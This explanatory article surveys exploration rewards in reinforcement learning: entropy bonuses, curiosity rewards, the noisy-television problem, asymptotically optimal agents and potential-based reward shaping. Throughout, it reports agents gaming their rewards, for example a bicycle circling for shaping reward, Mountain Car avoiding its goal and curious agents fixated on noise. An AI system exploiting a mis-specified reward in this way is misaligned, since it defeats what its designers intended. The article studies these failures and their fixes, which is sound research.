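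PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways, so their scores alone can't show that entropy caused the failures. A variant called SAC-AdaEnt gives a more direct test. At each situation it samples several actions and compares the values from the two critics. If they disagree too much, it updates the policy with the critic that leaves entropy out. In those situations it therefore works like SACLite, and everywhere else it works like ordinary soft actor-critic. Average scores, with standard deviations, were as follows (higher is better):

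| Training method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, weight 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, self-adjusting weight | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The SAC-AdaEnt agents steered and braked to get back on the track, and lifted the quadrotor to its path. The score ranges for SAC-AdaEnt and ordinary soft actor-critic overlap on both tasks, but the evidence is somewhat stronger for the quadrotor, where SAC-AdaEnt cut the average penalty almost in half and its scores varied much less. A self-adjusting weight helped the vehicle but not the quadrotor, probably because it applies equally to all situations and so can't reduce randomness only where precision matters. The change made in SAC-AdaEnt also improved soft Q-learning, another algorithm that rewards entropy,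 from −2,715 to −2,078 on the vehicle and from −6,083 to −4,499 on the quadrotor.

Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt to test their explanation, not as a practical algorithm. It has to compare the two critics across the range of possible actions in every situation, which they consider unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

### Other reasons for failure

Soft actor-critic (SAC) can also fail on robots for reasons unrelated to precision. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) traced its poor results on legged robots to three faults: badly chosen limits on motor commands, mistakes in handling episodes that ran out of time, and slow spread of reward information through the critic. After they corrected these, SAC matched PPO on seven robots walking over rough ground and beat it on humanoids, with entropy still in the critic. This makes Zhang and colleagues' quadruped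 result harder to interpret, since they didn't test SAC-AdaEnt on that robot.

However, Sabatini and colleagues started with an entropy weight of 0.001, which is 200 times lower than 0.2. The comparison is rough because rewards differ in scale between tasks, but at that weight, keeping a motor within a tenth of its range reduces the entropy bonus by only 0.0023 per step. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses the same starting weight and caps the spread of the actions, because a high weight combined with a wide spread sometimes made training unstable. The humanoids learned to walk in less time than with PPO, even when they were pushed every one to three seconds.

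Another remedy is to move the randomness to joints where it does little harm. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each joint a learned multiplier on its randomness and fixes the average multiplier at 1, so more noise in one joint means less in another. The agent learned to put almost no noise in critical joints and to vary the others. On a basketball task and a hard balancing task, its final scores were 1.8 and 3.5 times those of a strong method without an entropy reward. Changes to the critic also contributed to the gain, but the balancing result shows that an agent can do precise work with an entropy reward.

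### When the distortion helps

On the other three tasks, soft actor-critic beat PPO, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion of values. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learns to jump forward. Partway through training, the critic without entropy favoured stable poses, such as bending the knee, while the critic with entropy favoured leaning forward, which was riskier and, as far as the agent knew at that point, worse. But by leaning forward, the agent gained experience that helped it learn to hop better.

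In the obstacle task, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal directly behind it. It gained reward for getting closer to the goal, so walking up to the wall increased its reward. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall, and as the spread of its actions narrowed, it stopped trying the moves that would have taken it around the end. Entropy kept the soft actor-critic agent trying those moves, and it reached the goal. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up and balance, both algorithms swung the arm up, but PPO kept letting it fall. PPO had no entropy bonus in these runs, so they don't show that the bonus has to be part of the return. An entropy regularizer might have been enough to keep PPO exploring.

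Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) explain the benefit more generally in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They placed an agent in a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, and calculated the direction of every policy update exactly, so sampling error couldn't affect the result. Without entropy, about 25 per cent of starting points still led to the smaller reward. A valley of poor policies separated the two solutions, and a method that only moves uphill can't cross it. When the researchers added entropy to the reward and reduced its weight during training, the share fell to zero. Randomness averages over many actions, which can turn the valley into a slope.

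Some simulated robots showed a similar effect. In Hopper and in Walker, a two-legged robot, final policies trained with more random actions scored 2 to 8 times as high as those trained with the least random actions. In HalfCheetah, another runner, the final scores were about the same. All these scores come from tests with the randomness switched off, so they don't include any loss from acting randomly.

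*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that as random policies make the objective smoother, they also move it further from the original problem. Reducing the entropy weight during training, as Ahmed and colleagues did in the grid, can make the early search easier without leaving the objective distorted at the end. The vehicle and quadrotor agents did not have this correction because their weight was fixed at 0.2.

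### Robustness to disturbances

An entropy reward can also help an agent perform well when conditions differ from those in training. Eysenbach and Levine proved this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) for changes to the reward and, in a weaker form, for changes to how the environment responds to actions.

Their argument about rewards applies even to two slot machines, one paying 2 and the other 1. Suppose an adversary who knows the agent's policy can lower the payments by d₁ and d₂, as long as log(exp d₁ + exp d₂) is at most 1. If the agent always plays the better machine, the adversary can take almost 1 from it, leaving about 1. If it plays that machine only 73 per cent of the time, its average before any interference drops from 2 to 1.73, but the adversary can't push it below 1.31. For every policy, the worst case equals the expected reward plus the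 entropy, minus 1, so maximising reward plus entropy gives the best worst case.

For changes in how the world behaves, the proof gives only a lower limit on performance, and it requires training on a different, "pessimistic" reward based on the logarithm of the task reward, with an extra term for how unpredictable the next situation is. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the agent isn't guaranteed to be robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. They also find that robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight, which increases the entropy reward an agent loses by acting precisely.

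Their experiments support the idea. They trained agents with and without an entropy reward to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained agent still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Both failed at larger shifts. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the entropy-trained agent moved precisely past those regions and became more random afterwards. An entropy reward doesn't prevent precision when the penalty for mistakes is large enough relative to the available entropy reward.

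Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also found that entropy made policies more robust, in this case to noisy observations of chaotic systems. But Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that random actions usually spread an agent around a single main path, which helps against small local disturbances but not against a large obstacle across the path. Eysenbach and Levine's agents often did get around a new obstacle, so the result depends on whether training produced several distinct routes or only random variation around one. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that entropy can make performance arbitrarily worse for a designer who cares mainly about bad outcomes.

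### Whether the agent can recover

Whether the agent can recover from an error best separates the tasks where entropy helps from those where it misleads. Once the fast vehicle has slid far enough from its track, every action gives a similarly poor result. Acting randomly there does no further harm, so the agent collects a large entropy reward in a situation it can't get out of. Hopper's forward lean was also a mistake according to the value estimates at the time, but the robot could continue from it and learn.

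This explanation rests on a handful of tasks, and no experiment varied only how easily the agent could recover from errors. The quadrotor experiment came closest to doing so. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simplified version in which the agent controlled only thrust and pitch and the simulator handled the rest of the balance, but it failed when the agent had to control all four rotors. Controlling all four rotors made errors harder to correct, but it also gave the agent more actions to learn. Sabatini and colleagues still describe when entropy helps or hurts as an open question.

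In the two-state example, suppose half the actions in the bad state gave a reward of +1 instead of −1, so that going there no longer guaranteed a loss. The entropy-optimal agent would go there even more often, about 85 per cent of the time, and its average reward would be 0.76. Preferring the wide state would then reduce its average reward by 0.24 instead of 2. If a gust of wind shifted every action by slightly more than 0.2, the agent in the good state would miss its narrow window every time and lose 20 points, while the agent in the wide state would usually still gain its point.

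## What do curiosity rewards lead agents to seek and avoid?

The most common kind of curiosity reward can end up favouring randomness in the world, whereas an entropy reward favours it in the agent's own actions.

It works as follows. The agent sees an observation xₜ, such as a game screen, and takes an action aₜ. A network f predicts what the agent will see next. The agent then sees the real next observation, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

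r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

φ turns the observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features, because raw pixels are hard to predict. Afterwards, f trains on what happened, so the reward for the same event is usually smaller the next time.

Designers want the agent to seek out things it could learn but hasn't yet, but the agent is rewarded for prediction error whatever its cause. Suppose the agent earns 1 the first time it visits a corridor, and the reward halves with each later visit as f learns to predict what is there. All the visits together earn less than 2. If a screen instead shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25, so the agent earns 0.25 every time it looks, however long f trains. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever earns a total discounted reward of 25.

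### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no reward except curiosity to see what they would do. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no game score and no signal that an episode had ended.

Curious agents outscored random play in 70 per cent of the Atari games when they used features from an untrained random network, and in 75 per cent when they used features from a network trained to guess which action had led from one screen to the next. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they hit a limit in the game emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped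 responding.

Curiosity can produce good play, as in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, so hitting bricks earns curiosity reward as well as points. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because people design games so that looking for something new also leads to progress. But curiosity doesn't always help, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

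The agents also learned to avoid dying, even though their return included rewards earned after "game over". Dying only sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned very little reward there. This is a weaker reason to stay alive than the one an entropy reward gives. If every restart led to an unfamiliar level, the same curiosity reward could make dying attractive.

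### A television in the maze

The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms, with a task reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents that received only the task reward never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

Adding a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel, drastically slowed learning. The paper shows the slowdown in learning curves and doesn't give a single figure for it. Despite the distraction, some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training.

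Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in the games, and built the maze to demonstrate it. They also give the general rule that if the reward is the negative log probability of what happened, an agent with a perfect model of the world still earns, on average, the entropy of the next observation. Hidden information, or a rule too complicated for the network to learn, has the same effect as true randomness. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about exploration by language-model agents, still lists the noisy television as a well-known difficulty.

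### Predicting a random network

Later in 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues) changed what the agent has to predict. The method uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to produce the same list from the same observation. The reward is the squared difference between the two lists.

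The second network has one correct output for each observation and doesn't have to predict the future, so chance plays no part in its task. In the example of the screen that shows 0 or 1, the network soon learns the correct list for each picture, and the reward from both falls to almost nothing. Designers can also choose a fixed network that is simple enough for the second one to copy. The main remaining source of error is then lack of experience, along with any failure of the training itself.

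The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human player. The agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. On some other games, such as Solaris and Pitfall!, the method gave no clear benefit.

A comparison agent, identical except that it predicted features of the next screen, averaged 400 points. In these experiments the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents memorising a game. The agent therefore couldn't predict whether one more step near the edge of a room would take it across. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms because its prediction error stayed high there, so the noisy-television problem arose in an ordinary game.

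Random network distillation also has a weakness: its prediction target is deterministic, but its reward fades only as observations become familiar, so a television that never repeats a picture can keep producing reward. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) placed agents in a maze to find a red box and gave them a portable television with unlimited white noise, which they could watch anywhere. Agents with random network distillation did worse than agents with no curiosity reward. Le and colleagues then added a memory of past surprises, so that a surprise earned reward only if it differed from earlier ones. This raised the average task reward to 0.9, only slightly more than the 0.85 that agents earned without curiosity.

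### Playing with danger

Once the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, though nobody had designed them to do so. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations may be hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep a reward for rarity high where the agent is most likely to die. They based this on watching the agents play and did not test it, but it fits their record of one long episode. The curiosity reward in that episode spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, as well as when it picked up a new object.

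The way they calculated the return probably contributed. As in the earlier study, curiosity rewards carried on past "game over". The paper justifies this with the example of a player attempting a tricky jump towards a secret room. If dying ended her chance to discover anything more, she would be too cautious to try. Agents trained this way did find more rooms in the experiments, but it also gives agents less reason to avoid dying. The task reward did stop at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die, and repeat. But once an agent had collected everything it could reliably get, it had little task reward left to lose by dying.

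The curiosity reward was much less effective when success depended on choices made much earlier. The last room on the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once, so to reach that room the player must leave two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors brings an immediate reward. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for losing that reward, and the agents only rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

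### Losing the way back

Curiosity rewards run out as places become familiar. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that this can cut an agent off from places it has not yet explored. They imagine an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance, and explores all of it. The agent would still earn plenty of reward in the unexplored half of the west maze, but it no longer earns any along the route there. It may also have forgotten how to follow that route while learning the east maze.

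Distance makes this worse because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01 now. On the first trip, rewards for new sights along the route encouraged the agent to keep going, but those rewards are gone by the second trip. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem "detachment". Slowly restoring the rewards wouldn't necessarily help, since the agent could use them up again and get lost in the same way.

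The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and only then starts acting randomly. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 43,763 points with no built-in knowledge of the game, while the best earlier curiosity agents averaged about 11,500. This is good evidence that remembering and returning helps, but weaker evidence for detachment, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. Go-Explore also stops random actions from knocking the agent off a long, precise route. In addition, it searched for solutions in a version of the game without randomness, then trained a network to carry them out reliably in the normal version. The scores don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

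### Separating novelty from noise

Uncertainty about what will happen next can come from lack of experience, which more data will reduce, or from chance, which no amount of data will remove. Researchers call the first epistemic and the second aleatoric. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, set out the problem with a standard formula:

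prediction error = noise + bias + variance

Prediction error combines noise, which is due to chance; bias, which is what this type of model gets wrong on average; and variance, which comes from having seen only limited data. A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. Their network predicts the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted squared error. For the screen that shows 0 or 1, both errors come to 0.25, so the reward is zero.

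They tested this in small grid worlds where one action scrambled about half of what the agent saw. Ordinary curious agents visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the noise-estimating agents were almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the screen with random photographs. Agents using random network distillation or learned features got stuck on it, but the noise-estimating agents kept making progress. Without the photographs, both older methods did better than noise estimation.

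The method depends on a good estimate of the noise, but the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs it. If the network overestimates the noise, the reward can turn negative and drive the agent away from something it could have learned. If the network underestimates the noise, the agent is again rewarded for watching the television.

A different approach is to check whether the agent can explain an outcome afterwards. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who bets that a die will land on six and loses. They couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards they can infer that the die landed on a number from one to five. That fact and the rules of the game fully explain the loss, so they have nothing more to learn from betting again.

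In this method, one network takes the situation, action and outcome and produces a summary z of whatever was due to chance. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The reward is the reconstruction error plus a term that grows if z depends on the situation or the action. Without that term, z could be a copy of the outcome, so the reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would get no reward even for real discoveries.

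Jarrett and colleagues added this to an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, and compared the resulting hindsight method with plain BYOL-Explore and random network distillation in a maze with several kinds of noise. When blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore got stuck watching them, while the other two methods explored the whole maze. When random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, only the hindsight method did as well as it had without noise, though it took slightly longer. When the agent could call up the pixels itself by standing still, BYOL-Explore did so endlessly and random network distillation did much worse, but the hindsight method again did as well as it had without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the hindsight method explored most of the rooms with no task reward, while BYOL-Explore made no progress.

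The hindsight method worked despite all of these noise sources. Jarrett and colleagues prove that its reward falls to zero once everything learnable has been learned, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly and that training finds the best solution. In practice, they also estimate the extra term from a limited batch of examples. Noise that the networks can't separate from the rest of the scene could still attract the agent. Most of the main tests used three runs, and the test on ten hard Atari games used only one run.

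Results on the Atari game Bank Heist show how hard it is to measure exploration. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks that move at random whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. Curious agents learn to go in and out forever, dropping dynamite that explodes at unpredictable moments. Jarrett and colleagues report that the hindsight method escaped this loop and scored far more points. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a car stuck in the loop could score well by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of it. Their own fix made the car explore more of the maze but score less.

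Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress, an idea that goes back to the early 1990s. The agent earns the drop in its prediction error since the last time the network was updated:

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

The agent gets no reward for watching the random screen, because the error there stays at 0.25. In a corridor where the error has halved, it gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. A second network estimates the earlier error as an average, because comparing the model with a single old copy can give a negative result even when the model has learned something. Because the reward is logarithmic, the agent gets as much for halving a tiny error as for halving a large one.

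In a test with handwritten digits, the reward for random and predictable events fell to zero together after about 150 steps. Noise estimation needed about 400, and until then it favoured the random events. Hou and colleagues also used MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

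| Source of the curiosity reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise estimation | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

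Noise reduced performance least for agents rewarded for learning progress, but this method wasn't the best without noise, and its lead with noise is small compared with the variation between runs. In a 3D maze, these agents visited the most places when there was a noisy wall or an action that produced random pictures. Another method visited slightly more when there was neither.

Hou and colleagues did not test the hindsight method, so it is unclear which of the two copes better. Their proofs assume that the noise at each step is independent and follows a bell curve, and they say the method is hard to analyse otherwise. Noise that drifts or changes its pattern might look like progress for a while. Rewarding progress also gives the agent no more reason to study something the network can't learn yet than to study static, because neither produces progress.

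### When exploring can be fatal

All three repairs are meant to direct the agent towards things it can learn, and these include whether an action would destroy it. This hardly matters in an Atari game, because the game restarts. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and study agents that are "asymptotically optimal". In the strong version, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

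They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. It follows that the agent must keep trying, without end, every plan that a computer could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent followed one such plan in one such situation only 99 times. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that following the plan for the 100th time brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both worlds, so it would stop after 99 attempts in the second one too and miss heaven. It would then not be optimal in every environment. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

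Some of those plans may be dangerous. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. The agent can escape destruction only if it at some point loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world would nearly always have some way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version of the result applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time.

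Two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to how much they expect to learn, so pure noise doesn't attract them. They still end up destroyed or incapacitated wherever the danger remains within reach, and for these two agents the result holds even without the assumption about heaven.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, but not when. It applies only to agents that are guaranteed to succeed in every computable world, and none of the game-playing agents above has this guarantee. Designers can also choose to do without it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk and stop, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

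Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and learn from what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the action it believes will earn the most reward. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee initially assigns some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of acting, that it has only a finite amount to learn, and that it doesn't plan further and further ahead as time goes on.

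They tested an approximate version in a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

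Assuming that a mentor knows every trap is generous, and people often avoid dangerous actions without recognising them as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the mentor choose the actions instead of vetoing the agent's choices. A person may never think of a complicated and disastrous plan, but might miss the danger if an agent proposed it. Even with a perfect mentor, only Mentee's exploration is safe. The agent can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that its actions are safe.

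## Can an exploration reward be added without changing which behaviour is best?

Designers can add an exploration reward without changing which behaviour is best, provided the agent loses the reward again whenever it retraces its steps. Researchers worked out this condition for reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent through a task, after several such rewards had gone wrong.

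### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. It received reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

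Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four places and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between places has a reward of -1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If every move to the right between places earns a bonus of 3, a move right gains 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point every two moves. Without discounting, the agent does best by never reaching the goal, because it can always collect another point first.

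Discounting limits the total reward from the loop, but not always enough to make the goal the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at the left end can get about 51 by going back and forth forever and about 103 by riding straight to the goal. With a factor of 0.999, it can get about 501 from the loop and about 106 from the goal.

### Rewards that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids such loops. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

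F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever potentials the designer picks, the best policy stays the same.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, with discounting:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate situation cancels because it is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode that never ends, γᴺ approaches zero, so the result is the same as long as the potentials are bounded.

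In the bicycle example, suppose the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. A move right still earns 2 points, but a move left now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points every two moves, as it did before the reward was added. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97 points, also the same as before. The agent still gets an immediate reward for each move in the right direction, but it can't gain points by going back to repeat the move.

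Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows enough about the environment to rule this out. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this half of the theorem relied on an assumption about how the environment moves between situations, and that later work weakened this assumption. A reward of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it is.

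### Why the potential must be zero at the end

If the potential Φ isn't zero where an episode stops, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) rewards the agent for stopping in one place instead of another. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a starting potential of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gets 990 for choosing the first and 109.9 for choosing the second, so it picks the state with the lower original reward. Setting both end potentials to zero restores the original returns of 0 and 100.

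Leaving out the added reward on the last move doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the situations just before the end can differ just as much. The rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit. Any situation can then be the last, and its potential must be zero when it is, though it can keep its usual value in other episodes.

### Knowledge as part of the situation

Novelty rewards don't fit this formula directly. The formula gives each situation a fixed potential, so the added reward for moving from one room to another is always the same. The novelty reward for that move shrinks with experience, and no later penalty cancels it.

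*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the agent's knowledge as part of the state. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, starts with probabilities for the different worlds the agent might be in. Its state consists of where the agent is and everything it has observed so far. Entering a room for the first time therefore leads to a different state than entering it for the tenth time, and the two states can have different potentials.

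Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for 21 points per step. Moving to a nearby bush loses 5 points. The bush has a 10 per cent chance of providing 150 points per step, and otherwise provides nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Tasting the bush, then staying or going back depending on what the caterpillar finds, is worth about 600. Many common algorithms miss this because they compare only fixed plans, which don't change with what the caterpillar learns. Moving to the bush for good is worth only 280 on average, so such an algorithm keeps the caterpillar on the weed and never tests the bush.

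What these algorithms leave out is the value of information, which Lidayan and colleagues define as

V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here V* is the return that an ideal learner could expect, h is everything the agent has observed, and h₀ is what it knew at the start. An exploration reward helps when it makes up for this missing value, and a curiosity reward goes wrong when it estimates that value badly. When the agent watches a noisy television, its prediction error is high but the value of information is zero, because nothing on the screen helps it increase its return. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less to search.

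This diagnosis also applies to distractions other than noise. An agent rewarded for how much it learns can ignore static and still spend its time learning things irrelevant to the task.

### Potentials that grow with experience

Once the state includes the agent's knowledge, the potential Φ can depend on that knowledge. For example, Φ can simply be the number of different places the agent has ever visited. The added reward is then γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁), and the same cancellation applies over the agent's whole life. Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form.

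The researchers tested this by training a network to learn during a short game. In each game it could make ten pulls across two slot machines, one paying 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, without knowing which was which. At first the network switched between machines too much. The researchers counted its pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the network learned to settle down sooner and still reached the best strategy. When they added the count directly to the reward, the network stuck with the first machine to pay out, even if it was the one that paid less often, and never reached the best strategy.

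Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy within one environment, and in this setting the guarantee also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. The potential can't be set to zero at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. But a potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop growing, and from then on no policy can gain more than a negligible amount by raising it.

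In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points per pull. When the agent received a shaping reward whose potential was the number of different levers tried, it tried more levers than it did without any added reward, and still settled on the right one. Another agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy, in nats, of its last ten pulls. Pulling ten different levers in a row earned a bonus of about 23 points per step, more than twice the reward from the right lever. That agent kept switching between the right lever and the others.

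The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, and the lever experiment shows why this matters. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.9, so once the agent has tried all 100 levers, the added reward is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 per step. This penalty doesn't affect the choice of lever, but it would give the agent a reason to end the task early if it could.

Lidayan and colleagues had to correct for this in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. They compared three added rewards, with ten runs each:

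| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom, paid directly | The car climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting |
| Current distance, used as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but learning did not improve |
| Greatest distance reached so far in training, used as a potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it |

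The second reward may have failed because it penalised the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to build up speed. For the third, when an episode ended early, the researchers added the reward that the missing steps would have brought to the end of the episode.

The researchers also converted a curiosity reward. In a row of eight places with a noisy television near the start, an agent with the ordinary curiosity reward learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. The converted version had two potentials, one based on a fixed model's score for how unfamiliar a place was and the other on the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached. An agent with this version got to the reward at the far end sooner than an agent with no added reward. But the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand and gave the far half of the row the highest unfamiliarity scores, so the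 potential pointed towards the reward. The result shows that the conversion can work, but gives little evidence about whether a designer could do it without knowing where the reward is.

### Fading and constrained rewards

A simpler approach is to reduce the weight of an ordinary exploration reward to zero during training, as Ahmed and colleagues did with entropy, so that only the task reward remains at the end. But the designer has to guess the schedule. If the exploration reward fades too soon, the agent may not have found the task reward yet, and if it fades too late, the agent may have habits to unlearn. For example, the walking robot that did the splits was still doing them long after its entropy reward had faded.

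*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method that adjusts the weight of the exploration reward according to the agent's results. EIPO maximises task reward plus exploration reward on the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its score instead. EIPO gives the task reward more weight when the exploring policy scores lower than the second policy, and gives exploration more weight when the exploring policy scores higher.

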